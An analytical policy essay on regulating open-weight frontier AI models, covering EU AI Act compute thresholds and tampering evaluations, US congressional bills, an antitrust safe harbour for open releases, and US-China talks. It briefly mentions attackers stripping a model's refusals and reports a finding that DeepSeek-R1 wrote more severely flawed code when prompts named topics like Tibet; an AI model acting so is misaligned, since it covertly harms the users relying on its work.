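Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, well over the threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek's V3 was trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens, but only 37 billion of its parameters are active for any one token, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The threshold therefore misses some capable models that take less compute to train, and the European Commission can designate those individually.

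Above the line, an open developer has the same duties as a closed one. It must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers can show compliance by following the Commission's voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Its signatories agree to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. They also agree to test with the skill of realistic attackers and to make safeguards robust against attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. For an open-weight model, these testing and safeguard commitments amount to a tampering evaluation.

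Mistral, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and IBM signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the relevant one here. Meta refused, and none of the leading Chinese developers was on the Commission's first list of signatories. All of them must still obey the Act if they offer such models in Europe. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine them from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model, though not the copies people have downloaded.

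### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. According to Transformer, all three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has supporters in both parties and would set no binding federal safety standards. Crowell & Moring compares the act's principles, including internal risk management and independent evaluation, to the accord's. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for a model's unintended actions against other people.

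These approaches would affect open-weight models differently. Approval before release suits them best, because a refusal achieves little once the weights are published. A power to block without fixed standards is harder to use in time, since the regulator must first gather evidence about a model it may never have seen. Government evaluators inside companies could check tampering tests at Meta or Nvidia, but Moonshot would be very unlikely to let them into its Beijing offices. Liability would help Hugging Face after a break-in like July's. It might not help the victim of a deliberate attack by someone who had removed a model's refusals, because the model's actions wouldn't be unintended.

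Supporters of open models worry about approval rules in particular. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* criticises earlier proposals in Congress that would have allowed open release only for low-risk frontier models and made it a crime to upload, or even download, the rest. It argues for strengthening other defences instead, such as security companies that fix flaws and laboratory suppliers that control dangerous materials. Those defences are worth having, but that doesn't show that testing models before release is useless.

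Bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that incoming committee leaders, wanting to protect their own jurisdiction, were already resisting a special panel on AI, and that states may move faster than Congress.

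### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

American AI companies that agree on safety measures risk breaking competition law. An agreement to delay risky models, for instance, can look like an agreement to restrict output. The accord's signatories promised to meet regularly and set standards. By October, plaintiffs had sued over companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The leading developers have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a rule that would protect them from liability when they cooperate against security threats.

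The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, would grant the safe harbour only to companies that publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute wants businesses to have an alternative to Chinese models, which had 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. It also cites security reasons. The company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet, even if they were unrelated to the task.

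Each release would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the developer's intellectual property. The institute admits that this range is narrow, and it may be narrower than the institute suggests. GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.2 six months after GPT-5.2's release, so an American open model would have to be as good as a closed flagship less than half a year old. GLM-5.3 then came close to Claude Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws in Chrome. To compete with GLM-5.3 at hacking, an American company would have to publish a model with abilities like those that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos in April.

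Independent evaluators would also face unfamiliar pressure to find problems. Developers normally want them to find few, but a company that makes its money from closed models might welcome a bad result if it could then keep its model closed and still have the safe harbour. Lawmakers could avoid this by suspending the protection until the company released an acceptable version, which would restore the usual pressure to pass.

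Hedlin suggests that the government pay developers directly. It would publish performance and safety criteria and promise to pay for open models that meet them, at a total cost of tens of billions of dollars. This addresses open developers' weak incentives better than the antitrust trade does, because the payment depends on safety and goes to companies that want to publish weights anyway. But it would cost far more public money.

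### China's rules and the talks with Washington

China regulates AI mainly when a company offers it to the Chinese public. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers of services that can influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. They exempt research and development that isn't offered to the public. The rules clearly cover a Chinese company's chatbot, but they are much less suited to weights downloaded in Brazil, and they focus more on political content than on tampering. Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limiting foreign access to China's best open models. The aim might be to keep technology at home, but such limits would also reduce the number of dangerous models reaching the rest of the world.

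American and Chinese officials were due to start talks on AI safety in September, and Xi Jinping began a summit visit to Washington on the 24th. Relations over open models were poor. After the White House's accusation against Moonshot, the NSA and other agencies warned in September of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies. MacCarthy still thinks the two countries could cooperate on narrow technical matters, since they already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres. MacCarthy argues that the United States would have more leverage if every model had to pass a safety review before entering the American market, but the administration gave up that leverage by exempting open models.

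Hedlin argues that if only China publishes leading open models, an American proposal to limit them looks like a pretext for holding back a competitor. The two countries can make comparable promises if both publish such models.

Open weights would make such promises unusually easy to check. American testers could download a Chinese model and test whether it still had an ability that China had agreed to remove, without inspecting data centres, and Chinese testers could do the same with an American model. But they would learn of a broken promise only after the weights were public, so a useful agreement would also require the two countries to exchange some test results before release.
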